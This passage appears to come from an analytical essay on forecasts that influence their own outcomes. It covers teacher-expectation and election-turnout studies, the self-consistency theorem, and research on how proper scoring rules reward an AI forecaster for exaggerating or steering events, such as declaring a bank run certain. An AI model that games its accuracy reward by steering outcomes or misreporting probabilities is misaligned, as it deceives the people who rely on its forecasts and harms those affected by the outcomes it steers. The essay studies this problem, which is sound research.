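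The most famous comparison of this kind is an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968, which King and Mertens summarize. It took place in an elementary school that the researchers called Oak School. All the children took a nonverbal intelligence test, which their teachers believed could predict intellectual "blooming". The researchers then picked about 20% of the children at random and told the teachers that they would make remarkable gains over the next eight months. When the children took the test again, the supposed bloomers in the school as a whole had gained significantly more than the others.

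The researchers chose the names at random, so the forecasts contained no information about the children, and any systematic difference between the groups had to come from the forecasts' effect on the teachers. The outcome was a test score, which leaves less room for generous marking than an essay grade does. Rosenthal and Jacobson attributed the difference to how the teachers treated the children, for example in their manner or the work they assigned.

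Later attempts to repeat the experiment are harder to interpret. The press had widely reported the first results, and Biggs thinks teachers may have become suspicious when psychologists gave them a list of exceptionally promising students. He therefore treats the results of such experiments as a lower bound on the effect of expectations. Suspicion is a reasonable explanation for weak results, but one could offer it even if the original effect had been a fluke.

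Biggs reports a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many experiments, that estimates the size of the effect. When the researchers gave teachers the false forecasts at the beginning of the school year, the chosen students scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others on IQ tests, or about five points on a typical IQ scale. About 63% of them did better than the median student in the control group. These were the most favorable conditions, so the average effect across all the experiments would be smaller. Experiments with trainees in the Israeli army found a much larger effect, 0.86 standard deviations.

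Such experiments show that false forecasts can change performance, but teachers don't usually get their expectations from a random list. Biggs also cites data on mathematics students in Michigan, which researchers used to compare teachers' ordinary expectations with students' later performance, taking earlier performance into account. The average effect was again modest, but it was much larger for African American students, for whom moving from the lowest to the highest expectation predicted a rise from a C to a B+. Biggs finds this causal analysis convincing, but the expectations were not randomly assigned, so they may have reflected something teachers noticed about a student that the earlier results missed.

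Biggs also found that teachers' expectations were usually accurate, meaning they matched students' previous performance. The effects of those expectations seemed to fade over the following years. Most of the time, then, teachers' forecasts probably came true because the teachers knew their students.

### Experiments on election forecasts

Election forecasts reach people who can directly affect the result. Westwood and colleagues begin with a standard model of voting, in which a person votes if

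P × B + D > C

P is the voter's perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if their side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing a civic duty, and C is the cost, such as time off work. A forecast that makes the result seem certain lowers P, so it could keep supporters of either candidate at home.

Westwood and colleagues first tested how people understand these forecasts by showing 4,151 Americans an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared the respondent's views. Respondents saw that candidate's expected vote share, chance of winning, or both. Given the polling error the researchers assumed, an expected vote share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. But people who saw "55%" expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw "87%" expected 64.6%, a landslide. About 9% of those who saw only a chance of winning gave that number, or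 one very close to it, as the vote share.

Around 93% of respondents said they would vote, whichever type of forecast they saw. Since people give up nothing by saying they will vote, the researchers also designed a game in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and had them play five rounds as members of a team. In each round, a player could pay $1 to vote, which supposedly improved the team's chances. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, each player saw randomly generated forecasts of the team's vote share and its chance of winning.

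Players voted less when the forecast chance of winning was further from 50%. A forecast 20 percentage points from 50%, such as 70%, reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

The game differs from an election in important ways. A deciding vote was worth $4, the difference between winning $2 and losing $2, so a player interested only in money should have voted only if the chance of casting it was above one in four. Players also had no civic duty to vote and no other races on the ballot. But telling players that their group had around 500 members instead of around 30 didn't change the effect. They seem to have relied on a rough sense of whether their vote mattered, as real voters may. Westwood and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure voting in an actual election, where the size of the effect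 might be quite different.

Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change who wins. If a forecast keeps the same fraction of each side's supporters at home, the leading candidate still wins, so a forecast has to affect one side more than the other to change the result. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players reacted differently when their team was ahead than when it was behind.

The researchers suspect that this happened in 2016, when forecasts put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the presidency at between 70% and 99%. The audiences of the main forecasting websites leaned left, and Democrats were unusually confident of a comfortable victory. Clinton lost Michigan by only 0.2 percentage points, so less than 1% more votes for her there would have reversed the result. A small, one-sided effect could therefore have mattered in Michigan, but the narrow margin isn't evidence that the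 forecasts had such an effect.

Field experiments in elections have produced conflicting results, and most tested polls or messages about how close a race was, not about chances of winning. Before the 2010 elections for US state governors, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues showed some people a poll that indicated a close race and others a poll that didn't (*One in a Million*, 2020). People changed their beliefs about how close the race was, but those beliefs had no effect on whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between the two. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed people's beliefs.

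By contrast, a telephone experiment by Biggers, Hendry and Huber found that messages designed to make an election seem closer increased turnout (*Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, 2024). The method of delivery may explain part of the disagreement. Westwood and colleagues note that earlier experiments found effects among people callers reached, but none from postcards, which recipients may never have read.

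The largest effect that Westwood and colleagues cite comes from French overseas territories, where people used to vote after the media had released exit polls from the mainland, which lowered turnout by 12 percentage points. But an exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast of 70%, and anyone who hears it knows that most of the country has already voted. It's therefore plausible that a very confident forecast lowers turnout, but none of these experiments measured how much a published chance of winning lowers it in a real election. They also don't establish whether such a forecast would mostly discourage the leader's supporters, and so tend to defeat itself, or mostly discourage the other side's.

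## Can a published forecast still turn out correct?

In Westwood and colleagues' voting game, players voted less when a forecast made the result look certain. A forecaster who knew that publishing "70%" would lower the leader's chance to 65% could publish 65% instead. But that number would have its own effect, so the forecaster would have to adjust again. It isn't obvious that these adjustments will ever lead to a number that is still correct once everyone has read it.

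The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought published economic forecasts wouldn't turn out correct. Many of his colleagues in the 1920s hoped to chart the economy with new statistical methods. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Morgenstern argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928) that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that affected the predicted outcome. He believed this problem invalidated economic forecasts and didn't arise for forecasts of natural events. He also considered economic samples too small and too varied to support statistical conclusions, according to a blog essay, *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020).

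Better data might answer that last complaint, but it wouldn't stop a published forecast from changing the outcome. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes the standard example, from the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. So many growers believe the forecast and use their land for something else that the glut never arrives, and the price may even rise.

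### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Two papers responded to this kind of pessimism in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with prices. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with elections, where polls may draw voters toward the leader (a *bandwagon effect*) or toward the candidate who is behind (an *underdog effect*). Researchers still disagree about how strong these effects are, as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*.

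Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which does not influence events, from a public one, which may influence them. They assumed that the forecaster could make a correct private prediction and asked whether a correct public prediction would then also exist.

Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast. A high published forecast makes her supporters complacent, so that after a forecast of p her chance becomes

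R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

The *response function* gives the probability of the outcome once people have seen the forecast. If a newspaper publishes 60%, her chance drops to 50%. If it publishes 50%, her chance is 55%. But if it publishes 53.3%, her chance is also 53.3%, so the forecast is correct.

A forecast that satisfies p = R(p) is *self-consistent*, but it doesn't have to be self-fulfilling. In this example, publishing the forecast lowers the candidate's chance from 60% to 53.3%, and the forecast is correct because the forecaster allowed for the drop.

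Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning roughly that it has no sudden jumps. For a single probability, the proof uses the gap R(p) − p, which is how far the true chance exceeds the forecast. The gap can't be negative when the forecast is 0%, because no chance is below 0%, and it can't be positive when the forecast is 100%, because no chance is above 100%. The gap is continuous if R is, and by the intermediate value theorem, a continuous quantity that starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below must equal zero somewhere along the way. So there is at least one forecast p for which R(p) = p.

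In the election example, the gap falls from 0.8 to −0.7 and reaches zero at p = 0.8/1.5, or 53.3%. The same argument works for a price or a vote share with a lower and an upper limit. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces the intermediate value theorem.

The proof holds even if the forecaster's adjustments never converge. In the election example they do converge, moving from 60% to 50%, 55%, 52.5%, 53.75% and so on toward 53.3%. But if the response function is R(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who starts at 60% will alternate between 60% and 40% forever. A forecast of 50% would still be correct, and the forecaster can find it by solving p = 1 − p before publishing anything. Buck had thought the theorem required the adjustments to converge. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake.

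A correct forecast can exist, though, without anyone being able to find it, because solving the equation requires knowing R. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out how much knowledge this takes. The forecaster has to know how people form expectations and act on them, including how far they will believe the forecast. Suppose the newspaper's forecast has only half the expected effect because half the voters ignore it. The response function is then 0.7 − 0.25p, and the self-consistent forecast is 56%. A forecaster who publishes 53.3% will be more than three points too low.

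Palacio-Vera's own model leaves more room for correct public forecasts in some situations. It includes people he calls "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Everyone revises their expectations after a mistake. With enough hermits, a forecaster who can predict the outcome privately can also predict it publicly, even without knowing how many people will believe the forecast. If everyone is a tracker, credibility matters most, and a forecast that everyone believes can come true even though it would have been wrong if kept private. These results depend on his assumptions about how people learn from their errors.

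### Several correct forecasts for the same event

When people tend to copy each other, more than one forecast may be self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues give a response function for their example of a newspaper whose AI predicts a bank run:

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so any of these forecasts will be correct if the newspaper publishes it. Other forecasts will miss:

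| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

Anyone who reads one of the three self-consistent forecasts learns the true chance of a run, which is why Oesterheld and colleagues treat self-consistency as the standard of honesty. If the actual chance could be far from the published one, nobody could safely base a decision on the forecast.

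But accuracy gives the newspaper no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, since both forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09. The choice matters greatly to depositors and the bank, because the bank will probably escape a run after one forecast and probably suffer one after the other. Whoever picks the number is partly deciding what happens to the bank, and has to do so on grounds other than accuracy.

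Oesterheld and colleagues would ideally want a very capable AI forecaster not to consider its influence on the world at all. Failing that, they would want it to choose good self-consistent forecasts over bad ones. They also suggest a more cautious policy of using such a system only where there is only one self-consistent forecast and it is desirable. That policy would rule out the bank example, and following it would require knowing a good deal about R in advance.

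### When no number is correct

The 1954 theorem does not cover response functions that jump. Suppose every patient discharged from a hospital will be readmitted unless a nurse visits them at home. The nurse visits exactly those patients whose forecast risk is 50% or more, and her visits always prevent readmission. A forecast of 50% or more then makes the true chance of readmission 0%, and any lower forecast makes it 100%, so no single number is correct.

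The numbers are artificial, but fixed thresholds are common. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counselors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probability is below a certain level.

Harel collects several older objections to the assumption of continuity. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's vote share can be 50% or 60%, but not 53.3%. Newspapers round their forecasts, and readers round them further. Shops charge $39.99 because they believe many customers will balk at $40. If they are right, demand drops suddenly at that price. One critic, Richard Henshel, suggested that the theorem might not hold for anything in the real world.

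These examples show that an exactly correct forecast may not exist, but a nearly correct one often does. If the newspaper in the election example can print only whole percentages, publishing 53% makes the candidate's chance 53.5%, and few readers would mind the half-point error. In general, when a jump prevents a self-consistent forecast, some forecast near the jump misses by no more than about half the jump's size. A jump of one vote in a city of 100,000 therefore leaves only a tiny error, but the nurse's rule produces a jump of 100 percentage points, so the best available forecast is off by 50 points.

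Other reactions are harder for a forecaster to allow for. Harel describes people who set out to make a forecast false. For example, someone with the deciding vote might choose whichever candidate the newspaper considers less likely to win. He also imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. The news spurs an engineer to invent a technology that can. Nobody could have specified the response function beforehand, because it depended on an idea nobody had yet had. Harel concedes that inventions are just as unpredictable when no forecast prompts them.

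Uncertainty about the economy creates a further problem, which Jordan (1980) analyzed in *On the predictability of economic events*. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless predictions use only a very narrow class of data.

### Choosing the forecast at random

To handle jumps, Perdomo lets the forecaster choose at random between several numbers. The forecaster has to pass a set of statistical tests. Each test gives every case a weight between −1 and 1, which can depend on the forecast p and on what the forecaster knew about the case. The tester multiplies the weight by the error, y − p, where y is the outcome, and averages the result over all cases. The forecaster passes if this average is close to zero for every test in the set.

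If every case has a weight of 1, the test is only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. If patients over 70 have a weight of 1 and everyone else has a weight of 0, the test is whether the two averages match among those patients. Perdomo calls a forecaster that passes such a set of tests *performatively multicalibrated*.

He proves that an algorithm can find such a forecaster however abruptly people respond. The proof starts from *online calibration*, a game that mathematicians had already studied. In each round, the forecaster commits to a rule for turning information into forecasts. An opponent then sees the resulting forecast before picking the outcome, perhaps to make the forecast look bad. Even against this opponent, some algorithms keep the total weighted miss on every test from growing faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds, so the average miss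 shrinks toward zero.

However patients and nurses respond to forecasts, they can't be harder to forecast than an opponent who is free to choose any outcome, so the same algorithms will work on them. The forecaster runs the algorithm on n real cases, observes each outcome, and saves the rule used each time. For each new case, the forecaster picks one of the n saved rules at random and issues that rule's forecast. With 100 tests and a million cases, Perdomo's formula gives 95% confidence that the average weighted miss is no more than about 0.02 on any test. This holds for tests that are continuous in the forecast, meaning they give nearly equal weights to nearly equal forecasts.

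One algorithm that Perdomo uses, K29, comes from work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in 2005. Before each new forecast, it adds up the past misses, giving more weight to cases that resemble the new one and had forecasts close to p, the forecast it is considering. This gives a total S(p) for every possible p. A positive total means that forecasts in similar cases have been too low. The algorithm forecasts 100% if S(p) is zero or more at 100%, and 0% if S(p) is zero or less at 0%. Otherwise it searches for a p at which the total is zero, so that the next miss, in either direction, won't reinforce the earlier ones.

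That last step uses the intermediate value theorem again, but now only S(p), which the programmer designs, has to be continuous. The public's response can jump anywhere. The forecaster also no longer needs to know the response function, a requirement of the 1954 theorem that Palacio-Vera found stringent.

The result still depends on two conditions. First, the forecast can change a patient's outcome but not the information used to make the forecast, so the result doesn't cover loan applicants who borrow money to make their savings look larger. Second, people have to keep responding to forecasts in the same way while the algorithm learns. This is plausible for a hospital with thousands of similar patients. But a government that forecasts the chance of a recession four times a year would need 25 years to collect 100 cases, and by then people would probably respond differently. Perdomo's method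 is therefore much less useful for the national forecasts that worried Morgenstern.

### Passing the tests without predicting anything

How much it means to pass the tests depends on what they check. Suppose the hospital uses K29 and tests only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. The algorithm starts with a forecast of 100%, so the nurse visits and the patient stays home. Its average forecast is now too high, so it forecasts 0% for the next patient, who gets no visit and has to return to the hospital. It then forecasts 100% again, and the pattern repeats. Every forecast is as wrong as possible, but both averages are 50%.

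A richer set of tests eliminates this pattern and pushes the forecasts toward the threshold. Suppose the forecaster chooses at random between 49.9% and 50%. All the patients given 49.9% come back, and none of those given 50% do. A test that is continuous in the forecast can't detect this, because it must weight both groups almost equally, so their misses of about +50 and −50 points nearly cancel. A doctor who sorted the records by exact forecast would easily notice the problem. So calibration against a set of tests can be much weaker than calibration in the ordinary sense, where events given 49.9% should happen about half the time.

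Perdomo gives a subtler example, in which any single forecast misses by one percentage point. The chance of the event is one point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. His forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between forecasting 50% and a tiny bit more than 50%. The event happens about 51% of the time after the first forecast and about 49% of the time after the second, so the errors cancel out on average.

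As the second number gets closer to 50%, the average miss approaches zero on every bounded test that is continuous in the forecast. Perdomo writes in his introduction that the result covers all bounded tests, but his theorem covers only the continuous ones. A test that gave weight only to forecasts of exactly 50% would still detect the one-point error.

The forecasts hardly ever change, so they explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their expected squared error is 0.25, the same as for guesses about a coin toss. If the forecaster had always said 0%, the event would have happened 1% of the time, and the expected error would have been 0.01. Always saying 100% would have given the same error. The forecaster that passes the tests has, up to a vanishing amount, the highest expected error of any forecaster in this setting. Nobody could discover this from its own record. Perdomo proves that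 forecasters passing suitable tests are also *performatively stable*, meaning that no rival from a given class would have scored better on the outcomes that followed their forecasts.

He concludes that a good forecaster should *steer*, lowering its error by influencing the outcome as well as by predicting it. That follows if low error is the only goal. But forecasts of 0% and 100% have the same error here, and if the event is a readmission, patients will care a great deal which one the forecaster picks. The forecast of about 50% was also correct, since the event really did have close to a 50% chance of happening, though only because of the forecast.

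### Does this set social science apart?

Morgenstern thought the problem separated forecasts about society from forecasts about nature. Philosophers took up the question in the 1960s, using the term *reflexive prediction*. By Harel's account, Buck called a prediction reflexive only if publishing it changed whether it came true, and did so through the beliefs and actions of "social actors". Something about the publication or its effects also had to be abnormal or unexpected. Buck accepted the 1954 theorem and concluded that reflexivity posed no special problem for prediction.

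The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum praised much of this analysis in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”* (1963), but he disagreed that only people could make a prediction reflexive. As Grunberg reports in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), Grünbaum's counterexample was a fire-control system, a machine that aims weapons and obeys only natural laws. Such a machine might predict that a missile will miss, then send it a correction that makes the prediction false. Grunberg objected, starting from the fact that people make such machines. Buck said that he and Grünbaum seemed to be "talking past each other".

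They probably were, because the answer depends on how broadly "reflexive" is defined. If it covers any prediction that affects its own outcome, the missile shows that no human reader is necessary. Harel is interested in the narrower set of cases where someone believes a prediction and acts on it to get what they want. These require an agent, which in practice means a person, though he allows that an advanced AI system could qualify. They don't require social science, since the asteroid forecast came from physics and failed because an engineer believed it.

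Kopec (2011) argues in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* that philosophers dismissed the problem of reflexive predictions too early because they defined it too narrowly. They asked whether publication was enough to make a false prediction true, or a true one false. Kopec also counts predictions whose publication only changes the probability of the predicted event, and calls these *weakly reflexive*.

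This matters for scientists who test theories by their predictions. Kopec imagines an election with three voters, A, B and C, who will each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst's hypothesis is that A will vote for X, so she predicts that X will win. If she keeps this to herself, X has a 75% chance of winning if the hypothesis is true and a 25% chance if it's false. A victory for X is therefore three times as likely if she is right, and counts as evidence for her hypothesis. If she announces the prediction, the strength of the evidence depends on how the voters react:

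| What happens after the prediction | Chance that X wins if the hypothesis is true | Chance that X wins if it is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps it secret, and everyone tosses a coin | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| B decides to vote for X | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| A votes first; if A chooses Y, B and C both vote for X | 75% | 100% | 0.75 |
| A votes first; if A chooses X, B and C do too | 100% | 25% | 4 |

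In the third row, a victory for X is evidence against the hypothesis that led the analyst to predict it. In the last row, it is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than it would have been if she had not announced her prediction. If the announcement had guaranteed that X would win whatever A did, she would have learned nothing about A from the victory. She can't tell which of these situations she is in just from seeing that her prediction came true.

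The voter example is as artificial as the nurse example, and Kopec doesn't claim to know how often real cases resemble them. But his argument doesn't depend on whether a correct public prediction exists, so the 1954 theorem doesn't refute it. He left probabilistic forecasts for later work. Unlike "X will win", which is either true or false, a forecast such as "X has a 90% chance of winning" can move closer to the truth or further from it when it is published. Kopec expected similar problems with these forecasts, and thought that working them out would require scoring rules such as Brier's.

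## Does rewarding accuracy still produce honest forecasts?

Proper scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the true chance of an event, assuming that the report doesn't change that chance. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that John McCarthy made this assumption explicit in a 1956 paper, where he supposed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which studies how to reward written advice, still needs a version of this assumption, namely that an adviser's report doesn't affect the probabilities of the outcome used to grade it.

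If a forecast affects the outcome, the forecaster can lower the expected squared error by making the event less uncertain as well as by reporting a probability closer to the true chance. These aims can conflict, and when they do, the forecast with the best expected score is one the forecaster knows is wrong.

The conflict matters for training as well as grading. *AlphaBet* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast events, describes proper scoring rules as suitable for both.

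### When exaggeration improves the score

Suppose donors and volunteers flock to a candidate who looks likely to win. If a newspaper publishes a forecast of p, her chance of winning becomes

R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

The numbers are invented, but the rest is arithmetic. The only self-consistent forecast, and so the honest one by Oesterheld and colleagues' standard, is 60%, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Here is how it compares with some others:

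| Published forecast | Her chance afterwards | Uncertainty, R(1 − R) | Squared miss, (R − p)² | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Raising the forecast from 60% to 100% adds 0.04 to the expected error because the forecast no longer matches the candidate's actual chance of winning, but it subtracts 0.08 because the outcome becomes less uncertain. In this example the expected error is 0.3 − 0.1p, where p is the forecast, so it falls steadily as p rises to 100%. The newspaper therefore gets its best expected score by announcing that the candidate is certain to win, even though it knows she will lose one time in five.

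A calibration check would expose this. Over 100 such elections, the newspaper would call the winner certain every time and be wrong about 20 times. But its average Brier score would still be better than if it had published a perfectly calibrated 60% each time.

A small exaggeration pays for the same reason as a large one. If the newspaper publishes 61%, the candidate's chance rises to 60.5%. The forecast is half a point too high, which adds only 0.000025 to the expected squared error, while the uncertainty falls by about 0.001. In general, as the forecast rises from an honest value p, the expected error changes at the rate

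R′(p) × (1 − 2p)

where R′(p) is the slope of the response function, meaning how fast the chance changes with the forecast. This rate is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if the honest forecast is exactly 50%. Otherwise, some small departure from honesty improves the expected score.

Other strictly proper rules have the same weakness. In Savage's recipe, the expected penalty for an honest forecast forms an arch, which can be level at only one point. Anywhere else, the forecaster gains by moving the event's chance in the direction that lowers this penalty. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that such rules could reward pushing inflation, crime or mortality toward whatever level is most predictable, whether or not people want it.

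In the election example, the logarithmic score stops the newspaper from publishing 100%, because it gives an infinite penalty for a false claim of certainty. But the best report is still about 82%, and publishing it leaves the candidate with a 71% chance of winning. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several strictly proper rewards that, in its setting, all have the same best report. When the forecast influences the outcome, the best report can depend on the reward. For the election, it is 100% under squared error and about 82% under the logarithmic score.

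### Weak influence and self-defeating forecasts

The candidate's chance moved half as far as the forecast, which is a very strong effect. The next table changes the strength of the effect but keeps 60% as the honest forecast, with an expected squared error of 0.24:

| Change in her chance for each 10-point change in the forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Her chance afterwards | Expected squared error |
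|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 60.6% | 60.0% | 0.240 |
| 2 points | 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.239 |
| 4 points | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 5 points | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |
| 8 points | 100% | 92% | 0.080 |

In the first row, the newspaper gains only about 0.00003 by exaggerating, a difference that chance would hide in any realistic record of forecasts. The incentive to exaggerate becomes serious when the forecast strongly influences the event. The gap between the forecast and the event's probability is largest in the fourth row, though, because with even stronger influence the probability comes close to the exaggerated forecast.

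Self-defeating forecasts create a different incentive. In the earlier example of complacent supporters, the response function was R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p and the honest forecast was 53.3%. The best-scoring forecast is 52.5%, which raises the candidate's chance to 53.75%. Publishing 52.5% instead of 53.3% lowers the expected error only from 0.2489 to 0.2488, so the newspaper has almost no reason to mislead.

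The difference arises partly because the newspaper now has to understate the candidate's chance to make her victory more likely, so the forecast and the truth move in opposite directions. Each point of misreporting puts the forecast a point and a half away from the actual chance, compared with half a point when supporters joined the likely winner. The honest forecast is also close to 50%, where a small change in the chance barely affects the uncertainty. If the response function were R(p) = 1 − 0.5p, the honest forecast would be 66.7% and the best-scoring one 62.5%, more than six points below the 68.75% chance it would produce.

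### The bank run

The response function that Oesterheld and colleagues gave for a bank run had three self-consistent forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected errors below follow from their function, but they are not figures from their paper:

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
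| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI that picked the forecast with the lowest expected error would announce that a bank run was certain, which would make a run about 95% likely. It could instead publish an honest forecast of 10%, and the bank would probably survive. Under the logarithmic score, it would publish about 97%, and the chance of a run would be about 94%.

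Squared error treats a run and no run symmetrically, so it doesn't inherently reward causing panic. Announcing a run scores best here because this curve lets the forecaster make a run more predictable than calm. With a different curve, false reassurance could score best.

The scoring rule also affects which honest forecast earns the best expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one self-consistent forecast lies between two others, at least one of the outer two has a better expected score than the middle one under any strictly proper rule. A forecaster maximizing expected score would therefore not choose 60% in the bank example. Under an asymmetric rule, 10% could also score better than 90%, or the reverse.

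### How wrong can the best-scoring forecast be?

To find out how often honesty is optimal, Oesterheld and colleagues consider response curves drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves. With probability one, no forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both self-consistent and best-scoring. An exception would require the coincidence that either the response curve is level exactly at the honest forecast or the honest forecast falls exactly where the scoring rule's arch is level.

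"Almost never exactly honest" could still mean honest to within a thousandth of a point, so the size of the error matters more. For squared error, setting the slope of the expected error to zero shows that a best-scoring forecast between 0% and 100% satisfies

p − R(p) = R′(p) × (p − 0.5)

The left side is the amount by which the forecast overstates the chance. Since p is always within 0.5 of 0.5, this error can't exceed half the steepest slope of the response function. If changing the forecast by ten percentage points never moves the chance by more than one point, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most five points. For the logarithmic score, the limit is about 2.2 points.

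A forecaster can greatly change an event's chance and still publish a forecast close to the resulting chance. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case in which the only honest forecast is 80%, and the chance falls by 0.97 points for each point that the forecast drops below that. Publishing 0% reduces the chance to 2.4%. The expected squared error is then 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the honest forecast. The forecast differs from the chance after publication by only 2.4 points, even though the forecaster has made a likely event very unlikely. As the fall per point approaches one, the best-scoring forecast can be almost any distance from the honest one.

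To see what errors might be typical, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of events with five possible outcomes. They randomly generated 1,000 response functions, which determine each outcome's actual probability given the forecast. In each function, forecasting one outcome with certainty produced a random set of probabilities for all five. A forecast that spread its probability produced an average of those sets, weighted by the probability it gave each outcome. A computer then searched for the forecast with the best expected score. The search hadn't finished after two minutes in 52 cases, so these were excluded, leaving 948.

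The best-scoring forecasts had an average inaccuracy of 0.100. The researchers measured inaccuracy by squaring the gap between the forecast and the actual chance of each outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. A forecast that was seven percentage points too high for one outcome, seven too low for another and right about the rest would have an inaccuracy of about 0.1. The middle half of the cases fell between 0.042 and 0.138. The average distance from the honest forecast, measured the same way, was 0.152.

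Errors tended to be larger when influence was stronger (correlation 0.31). But the paper's supplement reports a somewhat higher correlation, 0.41, between the error and how far the honest forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal chances. This fits the two-outcome case, where a forecaster whose honest forecast was exactly 50% had no reason to change it slightly.

These simulations don't show how a real forecasting system would behave. The researchers calculated the best report for a forecaster who knows the response function perfectly and can search every possible report, rather than training a model to find it. They used only linear response functions, which leave out audiences that ignore a forecast until it crosses a threshold and then react all at once. The two-outcome simulations also excluded self-defeating forecasts. The researchers didn't fit the random functions to real readers,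 so the average of 0.100 illustrates how large the errors can get and is not an estimate for elections or banks.

### Can a better scoring rule restore honesty?

The maximum error in a best-scoring forecast depends on the scoring rule as well as the audience. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable rule can make this maximum arbitrarily small, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the event's chance responds to the forecast. They use an exponential rule, in which an honest forecast of p has an expected reward proportional to e^(Kp). Under this rule, a best-scoring forecast between 0% and 100% has an error of R′(p)/K, where R′(p) is the rate at which the chance changes with the forecast, so a larger K means a smaller error.

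In the example of donors and volunteers, where the slope is 0.5, setting K to 50 limits the forecast's error to one point. The newspaper would publish 62% and the candidate's chance would be 61%, which is much better than announcing that victory is certain.

The drawback is that the rule penalizes misreports much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With K at 50, the same misreport lowers the expected score about 4,200 times as much when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is a half. If a careless forecast cost a human expert $1 near 50%, it would have to cost more than $4,000 near 67%. An AI trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well near two-thirds and badly near a half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same problem. The disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks or the possible influence grows.

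The exponential rule also favors high probabilities over low ones. If p is the chance of a bank run, an honest forecast of 90% scores better than an honest forecast of 10%. A designer could reverse this by applying the exponential to the chance that no run occurs. But the designer would then have to decide in advance which outcome to encourage, and a scoring rule was supposed to reward accuracy regardless of the outcome.

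Oesterheld and colleagues prove that even this remedy fails with three or more outcomes, because no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every audience whose response stays within a given steepness. With two outcomes, the forecaster can only raise or lower one number, but with three, the forecaster can also shift probability between two outcomes in a way that hardly changes the score an honest forecast would earn. In the proof, a hypothetical audience responds to this shift by changing the actual chances to ones that earn the forecaster a better score.

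The theorem rules out a perfect scoring rule, but some rule might still keep the error too small to matter. When influence is weak, the proof establishes an unavoidable error of only about 1.3% of the slope. If the chances move at most a tenth as far as the forecast, that is roughly 0.001 on the scale used in the simulations. The difficulty with uneven stakes would remain.

### Fixed pay and audits

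Another approach is to punish misreporting directly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers a client who can audit an expert, for example by obtaining a financial institution's internal documents, and fine them. The audit is more likely to catch the expert when the report is further from the event's original probability.

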